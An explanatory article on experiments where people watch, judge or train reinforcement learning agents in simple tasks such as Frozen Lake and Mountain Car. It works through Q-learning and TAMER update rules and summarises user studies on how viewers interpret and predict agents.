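# Human observation and feedback on reinforcement learning agents in simple control tasks

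## What does an experiment on watching or teaching a learning agent consist of?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and changes its behaviour to increase the total over time. For more than two decades, researchers have run experiments with people and such agents, mostly in small tasks on a screen, and varied whether the people watch, judge, advise or take the controls. Some researchers want to know how well a person can train an agent. Others focus more on what people learn from watching an agent learn, how they teach it, and when they trust it.

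In a simple session, the participant watches a small figure on a frozen lake, a four-by-four grid of tiles with four holes in the ice. The figure starts in the top left corner and has to reach the bottom right. It wanders to the third tile of the third row, steps right and falls into a hole. The participant presses a key that means "bad". The figure reappears at the start, and the next time it comes to that tile, it goes another way.

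### How the agent learns

The lake is *Frozen Lake*, a standard test task from Gymnasium, an open-source collection of practice environments. Each tile is a state, and the actions are left, down, right and up. An episode is one attempt, from the start tile until the figure reaches the goal, falls into a hole or uses up its 100 steps. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, allow for policies that set one action per state and policies that set only the probability of each action. The environment reward is the score given by the task itself. On the lake it is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other step, including falls, so the only penalty for a fall is that the episode ends.

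Many agents learn by estimating action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. Later rewards usually count for less: a reward h steps away shrinks by a factor of γ^h, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. In Q-learning, the classic algorithm for small tasks, the agent keeps a table with one estimate for every pair of state and action (64 numbers for the small lake) and corrects one entry after each move:

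Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′))

Here r is the reward that followed the move, s′ is the state the agent reached, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The step size α sets how much one experience changes the old estimate. *Learning to Act*, a chapter of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, works through the rule with α = 0.3, γ = 0.8 and a table that starts at zero. The same settings are adequate for the lake if the ice is not slippery.

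When the agent falls into the hole, the reward is 0 and nothing follows, so the new entry for stepping right is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × (0 + 0.8 × 0) = 0. Without the participant, the agent learns nothing from the fall and may well step right again. If the program counts the participant's key press as a reward of −1, the entry becomes 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × (−1 + 0) = −0.3. This is lower than the zeros for the other three moves, so an agent that picks the highest entry chooses one of those instead. Counting the key press as a reward is the most literal way to use it. Researchers have devised others, including TAMER, an influential method from 2009.

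Information about the goal spreads backwards through the table. When the agent steps right from the tile beside the goal, it gets the reward of 1, and the entry for that step rises from 0 to 0.3. In a later episode it steps onto that same tile from the left, and the entry for that step becomes 0.3 × (0 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.072. When it then reaches the goal again, the first entry rises from 0.3 to 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.51. A viewer doesn't see these updates, so the figure may seem to stumble about for many episodes while the table slowly fills. In *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), another textbook, a demonstration on the four-by-four lake with reliable moves takes roughly 250 iterations to find the best solution.

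The agent also has to explore by trying actions that its table rates lower, because a wrong estimate stays wrong until the agent tests it. Under a common rule, the agent takes a random action with some small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest value. These random actions make the agent hard to judge by eye. In a well-known gridworld with a cliff along one side, the agent loses 1 point per step and 100 for falling off. A Q-learning agent with ε = 0.1 learns the shortest path, right along the edge, and keeps falling off because of its random steps. An observer who sees a single fall can't tell whether the agent has yet to learn about the cliff or has learned about it and stepped at random. Slippery ice creates the same ambiguity, because by default the figure on the lake moves in the chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slides off at a right angle.

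### The tasks, and why they are so simple

The same handful of tasks keeps coming back:

- In gridworlds such as FrozenLake, an agent moves tile by tile towards a goal. Experimenters redraw them freely. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, turned an eight-by-eight lake into a room where a cleaning robot has to reach the exit without breaking vases, and added two patches of dirt worth 1 point each.
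- In Mountain Car, a car in a valley accelerates left, right or not at all, and loses 1 point per step until it reaches a flag on the right-hand hill. The engine in Gymnasium's *Mountain Car* adds 0.001 to the velocity per step, while gravity takes away up to 0.0025 on the slope, so the car has to build up speed by rocking back and forth.
- In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. An episode of Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* brings 1 point per step and ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart reaches the edge of the display or 500 steps have passed.
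- In Lunar Lander, the agent fires a main engine, one of two side engines or nothing. The score in Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* goes up as the craft gets closer to the pad, slower and more level, and down a little whenever an engine fires. A crash costs 100 points, coming to rest earns 100, and a total of 200 counts as a solution.
- In Tetris, the agent places falling pieces so that they fill complete rows, which then vanish.
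- In Flappy Bird, the agent either flaps or does not flap at each moment, and so steers a bird through the gaps between pipes.

These tasks are not hard by current standards. Gymnasium's *Classic Control* lists Mountain Car and CartPole among the easier environments to solve. Small tasks are also practical because people grasp the rules in about a minute and the agent can make progress within a session. *RLLBC-Lib* (2026), an educational code library, starts from tasks with a finite number of states and actions because algorithms for them are typically guaranteed to converge, and because anyone can plot the complete table of action values at any point in training.

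These tasks suit experiments with people mainly because the experimenter already knows a good policy and can score the participant's judgement against it. In Frozen Lake without slipping, with γ = 0.8, the correct values along the best route are 1 for the last step, 0.8 for the one before, and so on back to 0.8^5, about 0.33, for the first. A participant who marks a step as good is right if no other action in that state has a higher value. Sometimes two actions are equally good, as at the start tile, where both right and down lead to the goal in six moves. Lunar Lander has no such exact table, so the participant's judgement is compared with a well-trained agent or a hand-written landing program (Gymnasium includes one). These policies are competent but may not be the best, so when a participant disagrees with one, either may be wrong.

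People may also judge by standards that the environment reward does not contain. Someone can understand the lake and still praise a wide detour around the holes, even though the detour has a lower discounted value. In Mountain Car, a good policy sometimes drives away from the flag, and a person who does not know that the engine is weak has good reason to mark this as bad. So feedback that scores low against the known policy can reflect poor judgement, missing information or a different idea of what the agent should do, and the experimenter needs to ask a further question to tell these apart.

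### What the person may do

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) sorts feedback along nine dimensions, including what the person intends, whether they give the feedback deliberately, and whether the system asked for it. Most experiments can be ordered more simply by how involved the person is, though this ordering is imprecise for intermediate levels of involvement.

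In the experiments that involve people least, they only watch. Researchers call this a passive condition when they compare it with an active condition, in which the person affects the behaviour, as some brain-imaging researchers have done. Both terms vary in meaning. In an active condition, the person may be correcting an agent or playing the task alone. Kaufmann and colleagues use "passive" for anyone who observes behaviour without producing it, including people who press a button to criticize what they saw.

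Implicit feedback comes from people who believe they are only watching. A program records their faces, gestures or brain activity and infers a judgement. Metz and colleagues point out that this requires a statistical model to turn the signal into a value, whereas a button or slider gives the value directly. Errors in that model affect what the agent learns.

Evaluative feedback is a deliberate judgement that behaviour was good or bad, given as a key press, a slider value or a rating. The value is easy to record, but the program also has to determine which state and action the judgement was about. If the figure on the lake takes two steps a second, it has probably moved on by the time the person presses the key. A rating after the whole episode avoids this timing problem, but a single number then has to cover every step.

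The person may watch two clips and pick the better one instead of rating a single piece of behaviour. Kaufmann and colleagues consider such comparisons easier to supply than ratings and less prone to drift in how people use a scale, but each answer provides little information. It is debatable whether comparing is more "involved" than pressing a key, since the person does no more within the task and usually compares the clips after the agent has acted.

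With informative advice, the person states which action the agent should take. On the lake, "down" tells the agent which of the four moves to make, whereas "bad" only rules one out. Giving advice also demands more of the person, who has to know the right action rather than just recognize a mistake. In the most involved form, the person takes the controls, either briefly to prevent an error or for an entire episode as a demonstration. Kaufmann and colleagues call shared control co-generative, and judge it less demanding than a full demonstration but more demanding than observing.

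### Which agent the person sees

The figure on the screen may learn from the participant, learn without the participant's input, or not learn at all. Experimenters choose among four arrangements, and the choice limits what they can conclude.

Having the agent learn live from the participant comes closest to real teaching. It lets a researcher study the whole loop, in which feedback changes the agent and the changed agent then draws different feedback. But the researcher has less control, because no two participants see the same behaviour and a skilled teacher soon faces a better agent than an unskilled teacher does. Hilpert and colleagues object that teachers' expectations shape both the feedback and the agent's behaviour, which makes it hard to isolate what the teachers understood.

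Their own experiment used recordings of a learning agent. They trained the cleaning robot for 10,000 episodes, saved its policy every 500, filmed the saved policies, and cut the resulting 94 seconds into an early, a middle and a late clip. Participants imagined themselves as teachers but could not intervene. Recordings show everyone the same real learning and shorten a training run that would be too long to watch. But a recorded agent cannot respond, so this design can't be used to study the effects of feedback, and viewers miss the hundreds of episodes between one saved policy and the next.

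A scripted agent gives the experimenter still more control. The experimenter decides beforehand when the agent will make mistakes and when it will appear to improve, and can show two groups behaviour that differs in only one respect. This is the cleanest way to find out how people react to a particular pattern of errors, but it cannot show that their feedback would have taught a learner anything. Scripted mistakes may also look unlike those of a real agent, and an attentive participant may notice that the feedback key does nothing.

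In the remaining arrangement, the experimenter trains several policies beforehand, say a weak, a middling and a good one, and shows them in some order or switches between them during the session. The behaviour comes from real training, and the experimenter knows how well each policy performs. Unlike a film, such a policy can act in situations that the participant helps to create. However, the agent doesn't learn during the session, so it improves in jumps, when the experimenter switches to a better policy. If participants credit these jumps to their own teaching, that shows what they believe about their teaching, not how well they teach.

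### What researchers measure

The obvious measure is agent performance, either as the environment reward per episode or as the number of episodes the agent takes to reach a set standard. In many designs, the agent never receives the environment reward, and the experimenter uses it only for scoring. Performance reflects a person's teaching only if the agent learned from that person. Even then, it also depends on the algorithm, since the same key presses can train one algorithm well and another badly.

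Measures of feedback describe the person's behavior more directly. Researchers log how often people respond, how much of the feedback is positive, and how long after the action it arrives. Silence is harder to interpret. Metz and colleagues observe that when people choose when to respond, silence may mean agreement; it may equally come from someone who was bored or unsure.

Researchers can test whether people understand an agent by showing them a state, asking what the agent will do next, and comparing the answer with the agent's policy. When the agent is capable, a participant who assumes it will do the sensible thing will score well without understanding it, so the informative items are the ones where the agent errs. Other researchers ask people directly. Hilpert and colleagues had participants estimate, in percent, how far the robot had learned the task, rate on a seven-point scale how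 relevant its goals, knowledge, decision making and learning mechanisms were, and then explain in their own words. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) relies on such free descriptions, which the researchers sorted using 18 codes, including one for any mention that the agent maximizes its score. Open answers can reveal ideas that no one thought to ask about, but the results depend on the coder.

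Some experimenters add a delegation choice because people may say they trust an agent but be unwilling to rely on it. The participant decides which of several agents should perform the next round, or whether to delegate it at all, sometimes with a bonus at stake. Comparing these choices with the agents' actual scores measures calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches how well an agent performs.

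Finally, researchers measure the burden on the person, usually with the NASA-TLX (Task Load Index), a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Researchers either average the six ratings or weight them by how important the participant considers each one. Because participants give the ratings from memory after the task, the ratings can show that advising felt harder than pressing a key, but not when in the session it became hard.

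## What do people understand from watching alone?

People who teach an agent are poorly placed to report what they see in it, because they expect it to react to their feedback. If a teacher presses the "bad" key after the agent steps right, and it turns left on the next attempt, the teacher will probably take this as a response. If it steps right again, the teacher may conclude that it ignored the correction. Either move could have been random. Hilpert and colleagues argue that all earlier user studies of how people interpret a learning agent share this difficulty, because the participants in all of them gave teaching signals. They therefore had participants watch from the teacher's point of view without giving any signals.

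People may understand less from watching a recording than from teaching the agent, because a viewer can't try something and see what happens.

### What viewers say about a learning agent

Hilpert and colleagues first ran an exploratory study in which they interviewed nine people for about 45 minutes each. Five were students with some exposure to reinforcement learning. All nine received a short introduction to the subject and then watched recordings of a Q-learning agent on the four-by-four and eight-by-eight lakes. One group saw two videos, each covering all of training, and the other saw six clips, each covering a third of it. The participants thought aloud, prompted by questions about what was happening in the agent's "brain" and why it was behaving as it did.

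Participants made 264 separate statements in the interviews, and four themes recurred. They talked about the agent's goals (23 mentions), for example that it wanted to explore; its knowledge (36), such as which tiles it had memorized as dangerous; its decision making (50), from trying out moves to following a system; and its learning mechanisms (18), meaning how it updated what it knew. These counts add up to 127, under half of the statements. A leftover category, with no count given, covers rarer topics such as perception and feelings.

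Participants who watched clips made about three times as many statements as those who watched whole videos. Hilpert and colleagues suggest that clips support richer inferences. But the clip group watched six clips and the other group watched two videos, so the clip group had three times as many occasions to comment. Both groups may have made about the same number of statements each time.

For the second study, the researchers recruited 34 people online. They used the early, middle and late clips of the cleaning robot, plus three clips of a robot arm that learns to push a box of medication across a table to a patient. The arm learned with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an algorithm for continuous movements that stores its estimates in neural networks instead of a table. Its reward depended on distance, with 1,000 points on top for delivering the box. After each clip, participants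 answered one open question per theme, such as what goals they thought the robot had. With 34 people, six clips and four questions, this makes 816 answers. The researchers split them into 1,105 statements and sorted these into subclusters:

| Theme | Subclusters, with the number of statements in each |
|---|---|
| Goals | achieving the outcome of the task (276); doing it efficiently, quickly or safely (55); learning about the environment (13); no goal (4) |
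| Knowledge | of the environment (89); of what the task requires (86); of how to carry it out (78); lack of knowledge (43) |
| Decision making | based on expected outcomes (90); based on past experience (65); random or exploratory (49); no decisions at all (28) |
| Learning mechanisms | from feedback, including repetition and practice (81); by exploring (59); by reasoning or remembering (27); no learning (12) |

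About 50 other statements were unclear or fit no subcluster. The participants' average relevance ratings for the themes were significantly above the neutral value of 4 for all three stages of training and tended to rise from one stage to the next.

The participants recognized that the robots were improving. Their average estimate of how much the robot had learned rose from clip to clip in both tasks and closely followed the reward the robots collected. The rise alone is weak evidence, because participants knew they were watching a robot learn and could expect later clips to look better. But they also rated the cleaning robot as having learned more early on and the robot arm as having learned more later, which is harder to explain by a general expectation of progress. Teachers also seem able to judge an agent's progress, at least with a scripted virtual dog, whose ability they tracked accurately.

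### What the open answers leave unsettled

The four themes look more robust than they are, because the questions in the second study already contained them. Someone who hears "What goals do you think the robot has in this video?" will usually name a goal. Participants rejected the premise in 87 statements, about 8%, saying that the robot lacked goals or knowledge, made no decisions or was not learning. But the study was not designed to find a fifth theme. The interviews are better evidence that people think in these terms unprompted, but the question about the agent's "brain" and its depiction as a little elf on the lake both encouraged people to see it as having a mind. Hilpert and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and for the second study they reworded the questions and replaced the elf with a cone-shaped robot.

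Before each set of clips, participants read what the robot was supposed to do and how the task rewarded it. They may just have been repeating these instructions when they said that the cleaning robot wanted to find the dirt, spare the furniture and reach the exit, and when they made at least some of the 81 statements about learning from feedback. The largest numbers in the table are therefore the weakest evidence of what a viewer can work out from behaviour.

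The sorting is also uncertain. A single investigator did the primary coding of the interviews, discussed the themes with senior researchers for 30 hours and checked them in a workshop with 26 people. The researchers then applied the same procedure to the questionnaire. They did not report how often two independent coders agreed, and they recommend that future replications do so. Some categories are hard to tell apart. A participant who said that the robot decides "to repeat movements that have been successful" counts under decision making, while one who said that it learns "by repeating its moves" counts under learning mechanisms. Both participants could easily have been expressing the same idea in answer to different questions.

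The most important gap is that Hilpert and colleagues sorted the answers by type but did not score whether they were true. Some answers cannot be true. One interviewee thought the agent had a sense that the second row was bad, and a participant in the second study thought the robot had divided the room into four quadrants. A Q-learning agent with a table stores a separate set of numbers for every state and has no representation of rows or quadrants, so it has to learn about each dangerous tile separately. Other answers are harder to judge. A participant who describes the robot as "calculating the right path" is right that its choices reflect expected future reward, but wrong if they mean that it plans a route, because it only looks up the highest number for its current state.

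People can misunderstand an agent's goal and still predict its moves well. One interviewee believed that the agent aimed to reach the exit as safely as possible. The lake's reward contains nothing about safety, but a fall ends the episode and forfeits the reward, so a well-trained agent avoids the holes anyway. The interviewee's belief would therefore have predicted most of the moves correctly.

### Predicting the next move

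A prediction test has a correct answer, unlike an open question. In the basic version, people predict the agent's next action. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes harder versions, in which people predict the next several actions or the action that the agent rates worst. The paper pairs these tests with goal prediction, in which people say what the agent is working towards.

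Qian and Unhelkar (2022), in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, turn the idea into a single number. A person's knowledge of a policy is the share of states in which the action they expect is the action the policy takes:

K = (1/|S|) · Σ 1[π_agent(s) = π_person(s)]

The sum runs over all states in the set S, and each term is 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they don't. The small lake has 11 tiles where the agent has to choose a move. A viewer who is right about nine of them has K = 9/11, or about 0.82. In larger tasks, researchers estimate K from a sample of states.

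Each agent in the following experiments followed a policy that the researchers had computed, programmed or trained beforehand, and did not learn during the session. This made scoring easy, but it also meant that participants were learning about a finished agent rather than a learning process.

Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, asked whether two classroom techniques, explaining one's own reasoning and correcting someone else's mistake, help people learn a policy. Participants studied two robots in gridworlds. In the Taxi task, a robot delivers a package on a four-by-three grid. It loses 1 point per action and further points in mud, and gains points at recharge stations. In the Skateboard task, a robot walks to a destination on a six-by-five grid and can pick up a skateboard that reduces the points lost per move. Narayan disguised the features,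 showing mud as yellow squares and recharge stations as green hexagons, so that participants had to infer from the robots' behaviour how each affected the score.

They could do this by a kind of reasoning called inverse reinforcement learning, which means working backwards from behaviour to the rewards behind it. Suppose the taxi makes two extra moves to avoid one square of mud. Since it loses 1 point for every move, it must lose at least 2 for the mud. If the taxi drives through one mud square in another grid to save four moves, it loses at most 4 points for mud. In general, let μ* count the mud squares, moves and other features along the taxi's route, let μ count those along an alternative route, and let w list the points each feature is worth. Because the taxi's route is the best one, w · (μ* − μ) ≥ 0. Each demonstration rules out the values of w for which an alternative would have been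 better.

All participants watched the same demonstrations, took the same practice tests in new grids, and got feedback when they were wrong. The 14 people in the control group only drew the route they expected. Another 13 also explained their answer in writing. The remaining 12 first saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it, and then gave and explained the correct one. Narayan based most of these wrong routes on the most common mistakes from an earlier study with the same demonstrations. One such mistake was to cut through the mud, as if its penalty were smaller than that of two moves.

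A test at the end of the session showed no significant difference between the groups, either in the number of optimal routes (p = 0.53) or in regret (p = 0.70), which is the number of points by which a participant's route falls short of the best one. Thirty of the 39 participants took a second test 24 to 36 hours later, which also showed no significant difference. Between the two tests, the groups that had written explanations improved on average and the control group got worse, but the differences in change were not significant (p = 0.59 for optimal routes, p = 0.23 for regret). Narayan reads the pattern as a sign of better retention, though five of the 13 people in the self-explanation group did not return, compared with two in each of the other groups. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group and perhaps 40. People did much better with the taxi than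 with the skateboard, where the tradeoffs were tighter.

The written explanations are more informative than the comparison between groups. Two coders sorted 363 of them and agreed on 78% of the 72 that both read (Cohen's kappa 0.63, which corrects for chance agreement). Of the 25 people who wrote explanations, 15 mostly reasoned about the reward or penalty for each feature. Four mostly restated the task, three wrote mainly about how confused or confident they were, two mostly copied the demonstrations, and one fitted none of these categories. Those who reasoned about rewards and penalties generally predicted best. This is only suggestive because the other categories had so few people, and people who are good at such puzzles may also reason in this way.

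In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) found that people use different methods to understand agents in different contexts. Sometimes they infer the agent's rewards, and sometimes they imitate, assuming that the agent will do what it did in a similar state. Choosing examples that suit the method people use can improve their predictions.

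### Choosing scenarios or being shown them

If researchers cannot be sure how a viewer reasons, they could let the viewer choose what to look at. Qian and Unhelkar compared three ways of choosing examples of a robot's behavior, with a limit of 25. Each example consisted of a state and the robot's action in it. In the first method, an algorithm picked all the examples. In the second, participants set up situations, for instance by moving the robot or removing an obstacle, and asked what it would do. In the third, they could mix the two. Each of the 24 participants learned about three simulated robots, using a different method for each, and then took an exam of 20 multiple-choice questions about the robot's next action. Half of the questions used randomly drawn states and half used states the researchers had picked.

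Participants averaged 75% on the exam, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. This is impressive for 25 examples, given that one of the robots, which sorted items on a conveyor belt, had about 80,000 possible states. For all three robots, participants scored higher with the mixed method than with the algorithm's examples, averaging 90% compared with 68% for the sorting robot. However, the effect of the method on scores across the whole experiment was not significant (p = 0.17).

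Even a significant result would have been hard to interpret. Each participant used each method only once, so the 22-point gap for the sorting robot is based on eight people per method. Compared with the algorithm's examples, the mixed method not only let participants choose but also used a different algorithm to pick its ready-made examples and added quiz questions. Comparing the mixed method with choosing everything oneself is cleaner, and those scores were similar. Qian and Unhelkar take the similar scores to mean that people are good at spotting what they don't know. Participants liked having the choice, and 92% rated the situations they had set up as important to their learning. One wrote that they were useful for testing a hunch about the order of the robot's tasks, which a viewer of recordings cannot do.

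The robot that many participants found hardest had the fewest states, 400. It moved around a room, entered the nearest odd-numbered door and avoided the even-numbered ones. Qian and Unhelkar suspect that its behaviour went against people's expectations, for example by sometimes driving backwards. If so, people predict a robot partly by asking what they would do in its place.

### When an explanation helps, and when it gets in the way

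The same habit appeared in a larger experiment. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) gives the full account of the study in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. The researchers built a small strategy game in which a tank stands between four quadrants and has to attack an object in one of them. The agent controlling the tank had trained for 30,000 games. The 124 participants were students who did not major in computer science and had never taken an AI course.

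At each of 14 decisions, participants saw the map, clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack, and said why. Then they saw what the agent did. One group saw nothing more. A second group also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the map that most affect the agent's estimates. A third saw reward bars, which split the score the agent expects from each action into its sources, such as damage to enemy or friendly forts. The fourth group saw both. At the end, everyone described how the agent worked.

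Anderson and colleagues measured understanding in two ways, by how well participants described the agent and how accurately they predicted its decisions. Descriptions earned a quarter of the marks for each of four ideas: the agent acts consistently, maximizes its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large and healthy targets. People who had seen both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than people who had seen neither (p = 0.005), but they did not reliably make better predictions. At three of the 14 decisions, they had the lowest accuracy of all four groups, and the people without any explanation had the highest. The researchers found no evidence that any group improved during the session.

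One of these three decisions shows how a good summary of the agent can lead to a bad prediction. The agent attacked a weak enemy. A participant without explanations predicted this, reasoning that the target had the lowest health of all the enemies. A participant with both explanations got it wrong, having concluded that the agent prefers enemies with more health. That rule earned marks in the description and was right in general, but it was wrong in this case.

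Participants' predictions were least accurate when the agent behaved unlike a sensible human player. It ignored enemy tanks unless there was nothing else to attack, even when one threatened a friendly city. At one such decision, 77% of participants predicted wrongly, many because they expected the agent to remove the threat. Most of those who predicted correctly had seen the reward bars, which showed that the agent's estimated score was higher for attacking elsewhere. At four other decisions, explanations were unnecessary because at least three quarters of the participants who saw none predicted correctly.

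The reward bars also showed a flaw in the agent's estimates. The agent expected large losses from damage to its own side, although it never attacked a friend when it had a choice. It had learned these estimates while still taking random actions, some of which hit friends, and the estimates still reflected those accidents. Only eight participants noticed this overcaution, and all of them had seen the reward bars. However, participants who saw the bars reported significantly higher mental demand on the NASA-TLX than those who saw only saliency maps.

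Explanations in words have done better in a different kind of test. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants watched part of an agent's route, predicted its next action, read an explanation, marked any errors in it and predicted again. The odds of a correct answer were 4 to 18 times as high with the paper's explanations as in three comparison conditions, one of which had no explanation. Accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who read explanations by human experts.

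The timing may explain some of the contrast with Anderson and colleagues, whose participants predicted first and saw the explanation afterwards, so it could only help with a later decision on a new map. When the explanation comes just before the prediction and concerns the same situation, people have less to work out. If it names the next action, the test measures only whether people can read the explanation. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* treats this as a limitation of next-action prediction, since some explanations need to mention the action.

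### Which moments a viewer needs to see

Explanations add something to the behaviour. A simpler aid is to pick out the most telling moments, since much of what an agent does is uninformative. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, do this with the agent's own action values. The importance of a state is the gap between its best and its worst action:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The four-by-four lake without slipping, with γ = 0.8, is an example. On the start tile, the best moves are worth 0.33. The worst move, bumping into the edge, wastes only one step and is worth 0.26, so the importance is about 0.07. On the third tile of the third row, stepping down is worth 0.8 and stepping right into the hole is worth 0, so the importance is 0.8. A summary based on this measure would show the tile beside the hole and leave out the start.

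Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS with versions of Ms. Pac-Man, using agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Each HIGHLIGHTS summary showed five short stretches of play around important states, without the score. In the first experiment, 40 participants repeatedly saw summaries of two agents side by side and chose one to play on their behalf, with a 10-cent bonus for picking the better one. The odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with randomly chosen stretches, and 12 times as high as with the first five stretches of the game.

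The opening stretches misled people when they compared the weakest agent with the strongest, which should have been the easiest choice. Participants often described the best agent as taking risks. They saw it pass close to the ghosts at the start but didn't see the points it collected later. Someone who watches an agent for only a minute is in much the same position.

In a second experiment, 48 people also saw summaries that avoided showing several similar states. These helped most with the difficult choice between the agents with 200 and 400 episodes, where the odds of a correct answer were 4.2 times as high as with the original method. But participants' confidence did not reliably show whether they were right. Participants in the first experiment chose better between the agents with 400 and 2,000 episodes after seeing HIGHLIGHTS instead of random stretches, but were no more confident. Amir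 and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary cannot tell what is missing from it.

The method also depends on how well the agent's own action values reflect which states matter. A badly trained agent may assign similar values to all the actions in a dangerous state, and the summary will then leave that state out. To compare two agents, *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) instead showed states in which they would act differently, and participants identified the better agent more successfully than with HIGHLIGHTS. These tasks do not require anyone to predict an action, and neither does the test in *From Actions to Words* (2025), in which participants matched a summary to one of three short videos of different agents.

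### Seeing progress and predicting behaviour

None of these experiments measured both how well people recognize an agent's progress and how well the same people predict its actions. Hilpert and colleagues asked about progress but not about the next move, and the researchers who tested predictions showed people agents that had stopped learning. HIGHLIGHTS comes closest to connecting the two, because participants had to rank agents at three stages of progress (200, 400 and 2,000 episodes of training) without being told which was which.

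The results suggest that people can recognize an agent's progress without being able to predict its behaviour. Progress is visible in outcomes such as broken vases or eaten ghosts, which a viewer can count without knowing how the agent chooses its moves. Participants who picked the better Ms. Pac-Man player often referred to such outcomes. But people mispredicted even a capable agent when it pursued its score in a way they found strange. Judging whether an update has improved a policy may also be hard, even for someone who can see the overall trend.

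How well a viewer can predict an agent's moves also depends on the stage of training. At the start, all entries in a Q-learning agent's table are equal and it moves at random. Even someone who could read the table would guess the next of four moves correctly only a quarter of the time, so a viewer can correctly judge that the agent has learned nothing and still fail the prediction test. By the end, a viewer may pass just by expecting sensible moves. The ability to judge progress and the ability to predict moves should differ most in between, when the agent acts well in some states and badly in others. Teachers also most need to predict moves at this stage, because they can know that the agent is improving without knowing which of its next moves will need correcting.

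## How can an agent learn from a person who only marks its actions good or bad?

A person can often judge an agent's move after seeing it, even if they couldn't have predicted it. TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) requires only this judgment from its trainer. Knox and Stone introduced the method for Tetris in *TAMER* (2008) and extended it in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) to tasks in which the agent acts too quickly for a person to judge each action separately. In both papers, the agent learned from its trainer in real time.

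### Predicting the trainer's feedback

A TAMER agent estimates the feedback that the trainer would give for each action in each state, written Ĥ(s, a), and takes the action with the highest estimate. When the trainer presses a key, the agent compares the press h (+1 for good, −1 for bad) with its estimate and corrects part of the error:

Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α · (h − Ĥ(s, a))

This is the Q-learning rule with the key press in place of the environment reward and a discount factor γ of 0. If the trainer presses no key, the agent doesn't change its estimates, since the trainer may be distracted or finished.

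With the discount factor γ set to 0, the agent ignores everything that happens after the action. This would not work for an agent that learned from the environment reward in Mountain Car. Every action there gives a reward of −1, so without looking ahead, all actions would have the same value. But a trainer who knows that the engine is weak can press "good" as soon as the car backs up the left-hand hill. Because the trainer has already considered the long-term effect, the agent only has to fit a model to labelled examples. The agent also has no incentive to seek positive reward cycles, which are loops of actions that return to their starting state with a net gain in feedback.

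The drawback of TAMER is that the trainer has to do work that Q-learning does automatically. On the frozen lake, Q-learning passes the value of the last step back to earlier tiles. TAMER doesn't pass praise for the last step back to the step before it, so the trainer has to judge that step too. Knox and Stone reduce this work by describing each action with a set of features and estimating the feedback as a weighted sum of them. In Tetris, one feature is the number of holes, which are gaps with a block somewhere above them. If the trainer punishes a placement that leaves a hole, the agent also lowers its estimate for other placements that would leave one.

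TAMER agents usually don't explore at random either. "Bad" presses lower the estimate for the chosen action until another action looks better, and the agent then tries that one. This makes the agent easier to judge than one that sometimes acts at random. However, the agent may never try a good action that the trainer doesn't know about.

### Sharing a late key press among recent actions

Knox and Stone's Tetris agent placed less than one piece per second, so trainers could judge each placement. The Mountain Car agent chose an action about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for trainers to judge each one.

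Knox and Stone deal with this by assuming a probability density f for the delay between an action and the key press. Each recent time step gets a credit, which is the probability that the press was about that step. If the step began b seconds before the press and ended e seconds before it, the credit is the area under f between those two times:

c = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = e to x = b

Suppose the trainer's reaction delay is equally likely to be any length between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds, each step lasts 0.2 seconds, and a press of +1 arrives just as a step ends. The trainer can't have reacted to that step yet, so its credit is 0. Each of the three steps before it covers 0.2 seconds of the 0.6-second range of possible delays, so each gets a credit of 1/3. Older steps get 0. If the press arrives halfway through a step instead, that step gets 0 and the four before it get 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6. The credits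 always add up to 1.

The agent then makes one prediction for the whole group, the sum of its estimates weighted by their credits, and corrects each estimate in proportion to its credit:

Ĥᵢ ← Ĥᵢ + α · cᵢ · (h − Σ cⱼ Ĥⱼ)

In the case with three equal credits, suppose the agent keeps a separate estimate for each pair of state and action, all starting at zero, with α = 0.3. At the first praise, the prediction is 0 and the error is 1, so each of the three estimates rises by 0.3 × 1/3 × 1 = 0.1, though two of the actions may have had nothing to do with the praise. If the trainer later praises the same action when it falls between two different ones, the prediction is 0.1/3, or about 0.033, and the three estimates involved rise by about 0.097. The estimate for the action the trainer meant is now about 0.197, while the estimates for the other four are about 0.1. Over many presses, the agent can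 pick out the right action, as long as the actions around it vary.

This depends on the assumed delay being roughly right. In the Mountain Car experiment, Knox and Stone assumed a delay uniformly distributed between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, which spreads the credit from each press over three or four actions. If a trainer takes a second to respond, all the credit goes to actions that came after the one they meant. If a trainer presses early, anticipating a good move, the credit goes to whatever the car did before it.

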